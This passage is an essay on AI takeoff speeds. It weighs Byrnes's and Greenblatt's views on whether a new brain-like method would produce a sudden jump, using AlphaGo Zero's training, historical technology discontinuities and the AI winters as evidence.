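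*u* is the hardest of the three factors to estimate. Graphics chips can run many kinds of programs besides neural networks, so existing hardware could probably be used after some engineering. The new method might still need data that nobody has collected, or months of adjustment before it works on tens of thousands of chips. Whether people see a jump or a steep climb depends on how much of that work remains when they first notice the method.

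## How close a new method's first useful version is to full strength

A new method can cause a jump without any overhang if it is nearly finished when people first notice it. Suppose it spends ten years doing everything worse than language models, then overtakes them and needs only a few more months of work to far exceed human ability. A graph of the best available AI would leave out those ten years and show a sudden jump over the few months. If the method needed five more years instead, the graph would show a gradual climb.

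Steven Byrnes expects a new method to go quickly from its first useful version to full strength. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote a long reply to him in 2025. Greenblatt also thinks AI may need something other than language models, so the two disagree mainly about what happens after someone finds it.

### A method that looks useless until it is almost complete

Byrnes believes that the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm across about 100 million similar units and starts out with almost no knowledge. The instructions for building it have to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also describes the rest of the body. Yet this one design let people invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that human-level learning has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it.

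Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, so even a mediocre one can repeat much of what people know. Byrnes expects a brain-like method to learn without that kind of imitation. It would have to build up to human-level understanding from scratch, and until it got there, language models would beat it at nearly everything and few people would pay attention to it. He also thinks that any flaw serious enough to keep the method from superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in practically every field) would keep it from doing impressive intellectual work, so it would do such work only after those flaws were fixed.

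He therefore guesses that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He thinks at most about two years would pass between the method seeming irrelevant and superintelligence, and he doesn't rule out getting from one to the other in a single training run. By contrast, he says *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models come to automate AI research, estimates millions of person-years. Even one million would take 10,000 researchers a century, so AI systems have to do most of the research in that scenario.

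*AI 2027* nevertheless also describes a world that changes radically within months. A formula from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shows how the two forecasts can share a fast ending:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

In *AI 2027*, AI is hard to improve and gets harder (its recalcitrance rises), but the effort that goes into improving it (optimization power) grows even faster. Byrnes expects AI to be easy to improve once the right method works at all, so a small team of people could do it without help from AI.

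He also expects the method to need only about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That would be roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, which ten H100 chips could perform in about two months. The jump wouldn't require existing data centers, though they would make it larger.

In 2025 Byrnes estimated that superintelligence was probably 5 to 25 years away, though he said nobody knows. He expects language models to get better and cheaper in the meantime, but never to be able to, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without help. His view is the clearest case of a stall followed by a jump, because he thinks the wait could be long but the final progress would be very fast.

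### Why a weaker version might come first

The usual objection, from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will normally do the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world before the best version arrived. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

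Yudkowsky objects that "before" might mean five years or five days before. The worse version might also be of little use. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely, though the rate of improvement is the same. So Christiano's argument rules out a jump only if the worse version is useful and arrives well ahead of the better one.

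Christiano thinks money makes both more likely, because companies have strong reasons to find and sell intermediate versions. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier. But he doesn't think a large reward guarantees that people will find an idea soon. In 2025 he pointed out that a million-dollar prize had not led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

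Greenblatt applies Christiano's argument to a brain-like method. He expects early versions to be inefficient and incomplete, and labs to combine them with language models, so that their benefits show up as part of ordinary progress. He also denies that a simple core means quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from that core to today's systems took years of research.

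Byrnes asks what could hold a method back for hundreds of person-years when it is already doing impressive work. Greenblatt answers that it could still be inefficient, and that the first system to match top human experts might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. If software improves sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, closing that gap would take almost four years, though AI researchers could shorten this. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will have used a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Byrnes replies that neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and that people would quickly find any missing tricks there once they understood the outline. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely.

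They also disagree about imitation. Byrnes imagines giving a woman a brain module that makes her repeat whatever she hears others say in the same situation. He thinks it would hinder her learning, because someone who doesn't understand a remark should ask about it rather than repeat it. Greenblatt thinks people do learn from others' behavior, and that a brain-like system could do so from far more text than any person could read. If he is right, a new method could be useful well before it is complete.

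### How large a jump Greenblatt allows for

Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance that a paradigm shift or another sudden advance in methods will cause a huge jump before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one will happen before AI is far beyond human ability. He considers a jump huge if it is worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps 400 times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as if they were additional computing power. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate the possibility of such jumps.

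These percentages include futures in which AI never needs a new paradigm. In the same discussion, he gives about a 65% chance that language models will be the main route to AGI, or to fully automated AI research, if AGI arrives before 2035. If the entire 10% chance of a huge jump fell within the remaining 35%, the chance of a huge jump would be 29% in futures where AI does need something else. On his figures, that is roughly the maximum, because part of the 10% could come from sudden advances within language models.

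Greenblatt gives only about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. This is narrower than Byrnes's claim, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt says he hasn't fully thought through his figures, and that in a formal forecast he would raise the 3% slightly out of respect for people who disagree.

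### What happened inside AlphaGo Zero's training run

Both of them use Go as a test case because AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without any human games to imitate. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain how it learned in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network that began with random settings played against itself, searching ahead from each position. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, and training pushed the network toward those moves. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

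After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of Go. At 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. At 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

Go programs are usually compared by Elo rating, which converts a difference of *d* points into a chance of winning:

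chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt estimates that AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating rose from 2,400 to 4,000 between hours 15 and 40 of its training run. That took it from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat above the best. A 200-point lead gives a player about a 75% chance of winning, and a player who is 1,600 points behind wins about one game in 10,000. So 2.7 times as much compute covered the whole range of elite human play.

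He warns that a single run can make progress look too fast. Training procedures make smaller adjustments toward the end, which tends to produce late gains. A network sized for a long run also isn't the best size for a short one. A run designed to stop at hour 15 would probably have played better than this one did at that point. DeepMind's later 40-day run, which used a larger network, also seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

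Allowing for this, Greenblatt estimates that ten times the compute raised AlphaGo Zero's ability by 2 to 4 standard deviations of ability among human Go players. He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, which is 3 above the best human. He estimates that covering the 5.5 standard deviations between the skilled player and the program takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

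For AI in general, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations of improvement per tenfold increase in effective compute once systems match top humans. He bases this partly on exam results, where GPT-4 did about 1 standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 with 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The rate is much steeper if extrapolated from human brain size. People whose brains are 12% larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests, which would imply about 6 standard deviations for a tenfold increase in size. Greenblatt gives this comparison less weight because brain size may correlate with other things that improve intelligence, but it would matter more for a brain-like method.

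The next table shows how much the rate matters, using his figure of 15-fold annual growth in effective compute.

| Gain from ten times the compute | Compute needed to cover 5.5 standard deviations | Time at the normal pace |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.2 (AI in general) | 38,000× | 3.9 years |
| 2 (AlphaGo Zero, low) | 560× | 2.3 years |
| 4 (AlphaGo Zero, high) | 24× | 1.2 years |
| 6 (brain size) | 8× | 0.8 years |

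Even at the steepest rate, reaching full strength would take most of a year if compute grew at its normal pace. But a lab whose first successful system was small could scale it up faster than that. If one gaming chip were enough to match a skilled human, the lab could get 300 of them in days. If the system already filled the world's largest data center, a 300-fold increase would take about four years at the recent fourfold annual growth in training compute. So the dispute over how much compute the first working version needs is also about how quickly a lab could improve it.

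### How long it took to develop the program

The 25 hours leave out the work that made such a run possible. Silver and colleagues compared four versions of the program, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how the hardware needed to play shrank over the same period:

| Program | Public result | Elo rating | Chips used in play |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics chips |
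| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 Google AI chips |
| AlphaGo Master | beat top professionals 60–0, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 Google AI chips |
| AlphaGo Zero | published October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 Google AI chips |

The method first beat a professional 15 months before it beat all the best players, so an impressive but weaker version came first. Two design changes account for much of the improvement. A network design borrowed from image recognition added over 600 points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Each change also helped on its own.

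The same history also supports Byrnes. Seventeen people wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper. If all of them had worked on nothing else for the two years after AlphaGo Fan, they would have spent 34 person-years, close to his upper limit of 30. Others at DeepMind no doubt contributed, and a board game with exact rules is far simpler than the world, but his figure isn't absurd for a method that already works.

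Across all methods, progress was much slower. Go programs took at least thirty years to get from beginner level to superhuman play, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Chess programs took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Progress in Go was uneven. Faster processors did little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Programs that searched by sampling many possible continuations then reached strong amateur level, but Gwern Branwen notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that their progress had also stagnated before AlphaGo.

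Even self-play had weak early versions. Silver and colleagues mention two programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that learned Go by playing themselves and reached only a weak amateur level. Christiano could cite them as the worse versions that came first, but Byrnes could reply that nobody outside the field had any reason to notice them.

### Which parts of the comparison each side accepts

Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. He calls the analogy imperfect. His main point is that getting a self-taught program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman took little more.

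Greenblatt accepts that the last part of the improvement needed only a modest multiple of compute. But he points out that, if the analogy holds, language models would already do a substantial share of human work before the new paradigm arrived, and the new paradigm would then need a year or two and enormous computing resources to outperform the best people. That is a fast takeoff by most standards, but very different from a small team with a few chips surprising an unprepared world.

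The record on compute supports him. According to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, needed thousands of Google's AI chips for several days. A Facebook program used 2,000 graphics chips for more than a week, and a third project used computing time donated by volunteers for over a year before it reached top level. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (2026), the roboticist Eric Jang says that by 2020 a program called KataGo had reduced the compute needed to train a very strong player 40-fold, and that a project that once cost DeepMind millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. Self-taught Go programs were superhuman years before they were cheap to train, but the expense didn't slow DeepMind because it had the chips.

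Go also supports Greenblatt on imitation, at least for the early stages. Silver and colleagues trained one network to copy human moves and another of the same kind through self-play. The imitator was stronger at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master combined the old approach and the new one, starting from human games and then improving through self-play, and it was already superhuman nine months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero later beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, which fits Byrnes's view that imitation isn't needed for top performance.

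According to Alexander, Christiano also thinks AlphaGo's jump was sudden because there had been little interest in computer Go, so nobody had invested enough to fill the gaps between the older programs and DeepMind's. He expects fewer such surprises in AI, which is attracting hundreds of billions of dollars. This is convincing for methods that investors already consider promising, but Byrnes predicts that investors won't see the method he has in mind that way.

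### Whether the brain works in pieces

One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that the brain's learning algorithm can't be an all-or-nothing method. Evolution works in small steps and generally keeps the ones that help, so the algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers who rebuilt it should therefore get useful results along the way. The reader conceded that one innovation might still supply most of the total value.

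Another reader replied with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Rat brains may also already contain all the fundamental ideas in human brains. Getting from one to the other required evolving extra blood vessels and ways to prevent brain cancer, whereas an AI researcher might make the equivalent jump just by changing one number and buying more chips.

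The steam engine shows that useful partial results on evolution's route don't guarantee them on every other route. But researchers don't have to copy blindly. A lab with only half the parts of a method has good reason to look for a way to make those parts useful on their own, because it wants results to show its funders.

Byrnes's stronger reply is that usefulness depends on the competition. Each improvement to an early brain only had to help an animal survive. To be useful today, a partial copy of the brain would have to do something that language models can't. A system that learned as well as a rat would be a major scientific achievement, but few people would buy it. He allows for exceptions in fields such as robotics, where an early version might earn money without anyone treating it as a route to AGI.

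Useful steps can also follow one another quickly. Alexander points out that modern humans evolved from chimpanzee-like ancestors in seven million years, a small fraction of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Christiano replies that AI companies, unlike evolution, are trying to produce useful systems, so their progress should be more even.

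### Evidence that could appear before the event

Byrnes expects the right method to remain an obscure specialty until shortly before it succeeds, so we can learn little from a quiet period. Greenblatt does count the massive investment in AI that has already happened as evidence of about 2 to 1 for a slower takeoff, because his own view implied such investment before superintelligence and the sudden view gave no reason to expect it. That evidence would lower 90% confidence in a sudden takeoff to about 82%.

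Hybrids that combine a new way of learning with a language model would be more informative. If Greenblatt is right, labs should at some point get moderate gains from them, perhaps a few months of progress each time. Byrnes expects that adding imitation would leave the new method no better than language models. Several successful hybrids would be strong evidence against his view, and repeated failures by well-funded teams would be some evidence for it.

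Researchers could also remove a candidate method's components one at a time, even in small experiments, and measure how performance changes. If performance declined gradually, weaker versions of the method would probably be useful. If removing almost any component made the system useless, as in the steam engine example, the method would be more likely to arrive abruptly.

Compute would be the most practical warning sign. Suppose a system is the first to do something language models can't. If it used 10^26 operations, its developers can't quickly multiply that by 300, and other people will have time to react. If it used 10^22, many labs could run it at 300 times the scale within weeks. Developers could also train the system at several sizes and measure how much its ability grows with each tenfold increase. If a system that used only 10^22 operations gained 4 or more standard deviations per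 tenfold increase, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view, and the remaining warning time might be only as long as the next training run.

Byrnes says language models will never carry out very large projects on their own, such as building that billion-dollar company. The most direct test of this premise is already under way. If a language model did carry out such a project, the case for waiting for a brain-like method would be much weaker, though such a method could still turn out to be better.

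## How often stalls ended in jumps before 2023

Engineers in many fields have had to wait for new methods, and some of their data goes back a century or more. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected figures on subjects from ship sizes to explosives to find out how often technology advances in sudden jumps. It again measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its worked example, a metric that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so it came 95 years early.

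*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes results for 38 trends. Ten events each put at least one trend more than a century ahead of its previous course, where that course was clear enough to make the jump obvious. They include Egypt's first colossal stone pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Another 53 events caused smaller or more doubtful jumps. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a clear century-sized jump in any given year, and such jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress.

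These averages probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to have them. About a third of the trends had at least one clear jump of 100 years or more, and Grace regards that share as at best an upper bound for technology in general. Jumps were also more common in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures.

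The results are hard to apply to AI because AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. Ryan Greenblatt considers a jump huge if it is worth two years of AI progress. At his figure of 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, ten years of progress would multiply effective compute by nearly 600 billion, and no AI discovery has come close to that. Jumps of two to five years, which would matter a great deal in AI, could therefore be common even if century-sized jumps are rare.

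Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that 14 of those changes coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a jump is often the start of a period of faster progress.

The method of measurement could explain part of the pattern, though, because a change of slope can look like a large jump when measurements are infrequent. If a trend that rose by 1 unit a year starts rising by 20 a year, and the next measurement comes two years later, the new record is 40 units higher. That rise would have taken 40 years at the old rate, so the record appears to be 38 years early.

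### Which of the largest jumps followed a stall

Of Grace's ten events, only the superconductor record clearly followed a slowdown. Ocean liners had been getting faster for about eighty years when an airplane first crossed the Atlantic faster than they could, and airplanes were getting faster when missiles surpassed them. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate before the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Explosives had improved slowly for a thousand years before nuclear weapons, so their slow progress just before the jump was not a slowdown.

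A lack of demand can also be mistaken for a lack of ideas. The Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels quickly. Grace suggests that engineers may have been able to build such a gun for some time, but that nobody had a use for one until the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away.

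A long stall can make the recovery look larger than it was, as happened with building heights. The tallest pyramid reached 146.5 meters, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. AI Impacts calculates that when the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, it was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in all-time record heights, but 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures standing at any one time. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to how surprising the tower was, and AI Impacts doesn't include the tower among the ten clear cases.

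### Superconductors

A superconductor is a material that carries electricity without resistance below a threshold temperature. Physicists have tried to raise that threshold since 1911, when they found that mercury superconducts below 4.2 kelvins (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. By 1974 the record was 23.2 K, according to *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026). It stayed there for twelve years. Physicists had reason to expect little more, because they understood the standard theory to rule out superconductivity much above 30 K.

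In 1986 two researchers who had switched from metal alloys to oxides found a copper-based ceramic that superconducted at about 35 K. The next year a related ceramic reached 93 K, and by 1988 the record was around 125 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts the first ceramic as a jump equal to 26 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the second as a jump equal to 140 years. Grace doubts the first jump because the earlier trend was uneven, so the clear jump came from the second version of the new method.

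The figure of 140 years depends on how slow progress had been. The step from 35 K to 93 K was 58 K, which equals about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 K a year. It equals only about ten years of progress at the rate of 5.7 K a year that AI Impacts calculates for the period after the discovery.

Even the later rate overstates the ceramics' progress, because it appears to include hydrogen sulfide, which set a record in 2015 but superconducts only under enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record reached 133 K in 1993 and stayed there for more than three decades. In 2026, Deng and colleagues raised it to 151 K by squeezing a ceramic, cooling it to 4.2 K and suddenly releasing the pressure. That is a gain of 18 K in 33 years, or 0.55 K a year, close to the pace before 1986. The improvement is also fragile, since warming one sample to room temperature lowered its threshold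 from 147 K to 143 K.

Progress in superconductors stalled and then jumped, but the rapid progress lasted only about seven years. The jump doesn't seem to have involved an overhang, because the discovery came from trying a neglected class of materials. If a new AI paradigm followed the same pattern, it could bring a sudden improvement, but another discovery could still be needed soon afterward.

### Crossing the Atlantic

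In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their average speed of 106 knots was about four times that of the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts counts the flight as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Airplanes themselves made no comparable jump that year. The Wright brothers' first powered airplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a nonstop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Engineers improved both speed and range over the next sixteen years. The gains in speed had no effect on the Atlantic record until airplanes had enough range to cross, so the first crossing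 added all of those gains to the record at once.

Grace argues that people could have predicted a later jump of this kind by watching the right trends. An intercontinental missile flies most of its route without power, so it needs a starting speed of at least 7,000 knots to cross an ocean, even by the shortest route. Rockets were improving faster than airplanes, so a large rise in the speed record was certain once a rocket could travel far enough. That rise came in 1957 and equaled about 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

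The argument about memory in AI relies on the same mechanism. A jump caused by better memory could happen without a stall before it. It also need not be a surprise, because researchers can measure reasoning in the meantime, just as engineers could measure the speed of airplanes over land.

Whether a new technology produces a jump can depend on the exact task. The first Atlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. For a 140-character message, it was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend set by ships, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

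### What usually comes before and after a major advance

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts study, later described the patterns he had noticed. The first, in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022), is that new technologies almost always start out terrible. The first ship to cross the Atlantic by steam power was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication, and Alcock and Brown crash-landed at the end of the first nonstop transatlantic flight. He thinks this happens because people who want to be first improve whatever the milestone requires and neglect everything else.

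Korzekwa's main exception is the nuclear bomb. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly and in secret, with very little material to spare, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thinks that without that pressure they would probably have built a useless test device first. He infers that the first version of an important AI method could be powerful if, for example, a government spent billions of dollars on it.

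Second, progress speeds up after the first version of a new technology. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic. Steamships doubled theirs in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but after the laser was invented in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than fifteen years. Computer hardware is an exception because it progressed smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology.

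Korzekwa's third pattern, the most relevant to stalls, is that major advances usually follow a period of rapid or accelerating progress. The laser, for example, followed electrical discharge lamps in the 1930s and argon flashes set off by explosives in the early 1940s. The brightness of light had increased fairly slowly from about 1800 to the 1930s, and hardly at all for centuries before that. The lamps and argon flashes, which few people remember, ended this long stall, and the more famous laser arrived when progress was already fast.

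That sequence looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a stall followed by a jump. It would also give people some warning, because a smaller advance after a long quiet period could mean a larger one is coming. Korzekwa concludes that progress before an important new AI method is more likely to be accelerating than stagnant. His fourth pattern is that experts tend to disagree about which methods will work until one does, so disagreement about the next paradigm is not evidence that it is far off.

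He acknowledges that this evidence is weak. He didn't test the patterns statistically, and most of his examples came from the same collection of suspected jumps. Technology in general accelerated between about 1700 and 2000, which alone may explain why so many inventions followed a period of fast progress. He estimates a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong. If the patterns were independent and equally reliable, that would mean about 84% confidence in each.

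### The first AI winter

People usually describe two "AI winters," one from about 1974 to 1980 and a longer one that began in the late 1980s. In each, funders lost patience after researchers promised more than their methods could deliver.

Machine translation ran into trouble even earlier. A 1954 demonstration translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and newspapers reported that a bilingual machine had arrived. The American government then spent about $20 million on machine translation. In 1966 an expert committee called ALPAC found that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government stopped funding it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. The same year, Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and the main funder of American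 AI, from paying for work without a direct military purpose.

The historian Thomas Haigh argues in his Communications of the ACM article *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that the field as a whole kept growing. SIGART, the AI group within the main American association for computing, grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23% a year during what should have been the worst of the winter. Haigh thinks the cuts mainly hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. He also doubts that Lighthill caused an international collapse, since the British research council had commissioned the report to justify ending its support for a single laboratory in Edinburgh.

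Membership figures measure interest in AI, not how well the programs worked. Haigh accepts that the methods of the time did not achieve the main things promised for them. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any human job in an organization. Researchers later found that many of AI's basic problems, including planning and learning, belonged to a class for which the computing time seems to grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger. AI's capabilities may well have stalled during the 1970s, but neither the funding cuts nor the membership figures can establish that.

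### The second winter and the recovery

The evidence for a second winter is stronger. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh, blames it on expert systems, programs that imitated specialists by applying rules that engineers wrote after interviewing them. The most famous, XCON, turned customers' orders for computers into lists of parts, and its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 the company had 59 technical employees maintaining its expert systems. Software meant to replace experts required companies to hire new ones to maintain it, and most couldn't afford a staff like Digital's.

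Faster computers did little to solve this problem. DARPA (formerly ARPA) started a large program in 1983, assuming that existing AI methods would be ready for wide use once hardware improved. Hardware improved, but DARPA abandoned the program's main project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak in the 1980s, and mentions were still falling. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, between 1995 and 2010.

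Meanwhile, the computer industry kept making better chips for other customers. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, as Moore's law holds, a chip in 2012 had almost 6,000 times as many as one in 1987. People who predict a stall and then a jump have this kind of overhang in mind. Neural networks were the method that could eventually use the extra computing power, but few AI researchers were interested in them. One of the two leading textbooks of the 1980s dismissed them in two sentences, on the grounds that nobody had had any success with them.

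AI's reputation and the expert-systems business declined during these years, but AI programs kept improving at many tasks. Chess programs improved steadily throughout, and DARPA's work on speech recognition went well even as its other projects disappointed. In the 1970s, DARPA had cut off a speech project at Carnegie Mellon University because it felt misled about what the system could do. Commercial products later used statistical methods from that project, and by 2001 speech recognition was a $4 billion market.

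Research on neural networks also continued, under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, because most people took "AI" to mean programs based on rules and logic. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, summarizes a later part of Haigh's history, in which the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. This partly supports Scott Alexander's prediction that labs will turn to other proposals if language models stall. But about twenty-five years passed between the collapse of expert systems and the success of deep learning. Labs today have far more money and computing power, so they could test alternatives much faster.

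### Image recognition

In 2009 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students released ImageNet, a collection of labeled images that later gave rise to an annual contest in which programs labeled photographs. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, researchers doubted that so many images would help the methods of the time, and the collection attracted little attention at first. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto used it to train a neural network called AlexNet, which won the contest easily. That result did more than any other to revive neural networks.

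The best program in the first contest, in 2010, had an error rate of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*. The 2011 winner reduced it to 25.8%, and AlexNet reduced it to 16.4%, or 15.3% in a version that learned from extra images. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates the size of this advance in three ways:

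- The raw error fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 9.4 in 2012. AlexNet was therefore three years ahead of the trend.
- On a logarithmic scale, where halving the error always counts the same, it was four years ahead.
- If progress means the number of images per mistake (1 divided by the error rate), it was six years ahead.

AI Impacts prefers the last two, because reducing an error rate from 2% to 1% is probably harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%. But all three figures depend on the improvement between two contests. On the raw scale, AlexNet would have been only 1.5 years ahead if the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point lower, at 24.8%, and 6.4 years ahead if it had been one point higher. Two years of results are also too few to show whether image recognition had stalled before AlexNet.

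Later contests make AlexNet look more like the start of a faster trend. It cut the error rate by 36% in one year, after a 9% fall the year before. The rate then fell by an average of 40% a year over the next three years, reaching 3.6% in 2015, when a much deeper neural network from Microsoft won.

By 2012, researchers had been using neural networks to recognize handwritten characters since at least 1998, graphics chips had become fast and cheap, and Li's images had been available for three years. AlexNet's jump still equaled only three to six years of progress. One reason is that the other teams had the same images and similar computers, so their methods had already used some of the overhang. The contest measured AlexNet's lead over those methods, so it didn't show how much neural networks had improved since the 1990s.

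### Chess

Chess has a much longer record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that plays programs against one another on standard computers. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating rose in a nearly straight line. The only notable departure was the 2008 jump already mentioned, which by this calculation equaled about four years of progress.

At least part of that jump came from new equipment. The association had begun running some programs on a computer with a faster processor and eight times as much memory, and the average program gained about 120 points. At about the same time, the program Rybka 3 replaced an earlier version at the top of the list. AI Impacts quotes an earlier report by Grace, which says that two other rating lists also showed large jumps even though they hadn't changed their computers. This conflicts with hippke's view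 that the jump is an artifact. More likely, a real advance in software coincided with the new computers.

The measured cases compare as follows:

| Case | Before the rise | Size, in years at the earlier rate | What had accumulated | Afterward |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Superconductors, 1986–87 | no new record for 12 years | 26, then 140 | apparently little | fast until 1993, then almost flat |
| Atlantic flight, 1919 | steady progress | 351 | 16 years of better aircraft | faster progress for decades |
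| Image recognition, 2012 | slow progress, but only two contests | 3 to 6 | images, graphics chips and known methods | three years at least as fast |
| Chess, 2008 | steady progress | 4 | faster computers not yet in use | steady progress |

Neither AI case has a documented stall before the jump. Go is a better candidate for a stall that ended in a jump, since its programs had stagnated before AlphaGo. Grace warns that two AI trends are too few to judge whether AI differs from other technologies. The rises in both were far below her ten-year threshold, but they would still count as jumps in a debate about AI, where four years is a long time.

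### Single tasks and the field as a whole

On single tasks, sudden progress worth several years has happened often enough that it should not be surprising. Progress in AI as a whole has been smoother, partly because different tasks jumped at different times. For example, suppose an index averages ten tasks, and each task suddenly gains five years of progress once in a decade, each in a different year. One task's jump would add half a year to the average each year, so the index would rise 1.5 times as fast as before without showing a jump.

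Before the 2020s, AI research was roughly divided by task. One group wrote chess programs, another worked on speech, and a discovery could take years to spread from one task to the next. Deep learning transformed image recognition in 2012, reached top-level Go in 2016 and changed language processing most after the transformer appeared in 2017. For the field as a whole, the change from rules to neural networks was therefore closest to a handoff followed by faster progress. Neural networks had improved for decades outside the mainstream before they overtook the established methods on one task after another.

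However, expert systems failed long before neural networks were ready to replace them. People who judged AI by its ability to do expert work would have seen a stall of perhaps twenty years, even though there was none in chess ratings.

The record before 2023 may also understate how suddenly AI could advance now. A language model uses one network for translation, programming, mathematics and thousands of other tasks. A discovery that improves that network can improve performance on most of these tasks in the same month, so jumps on individual tasks no longer average out across the field.

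### Stalls that never ended

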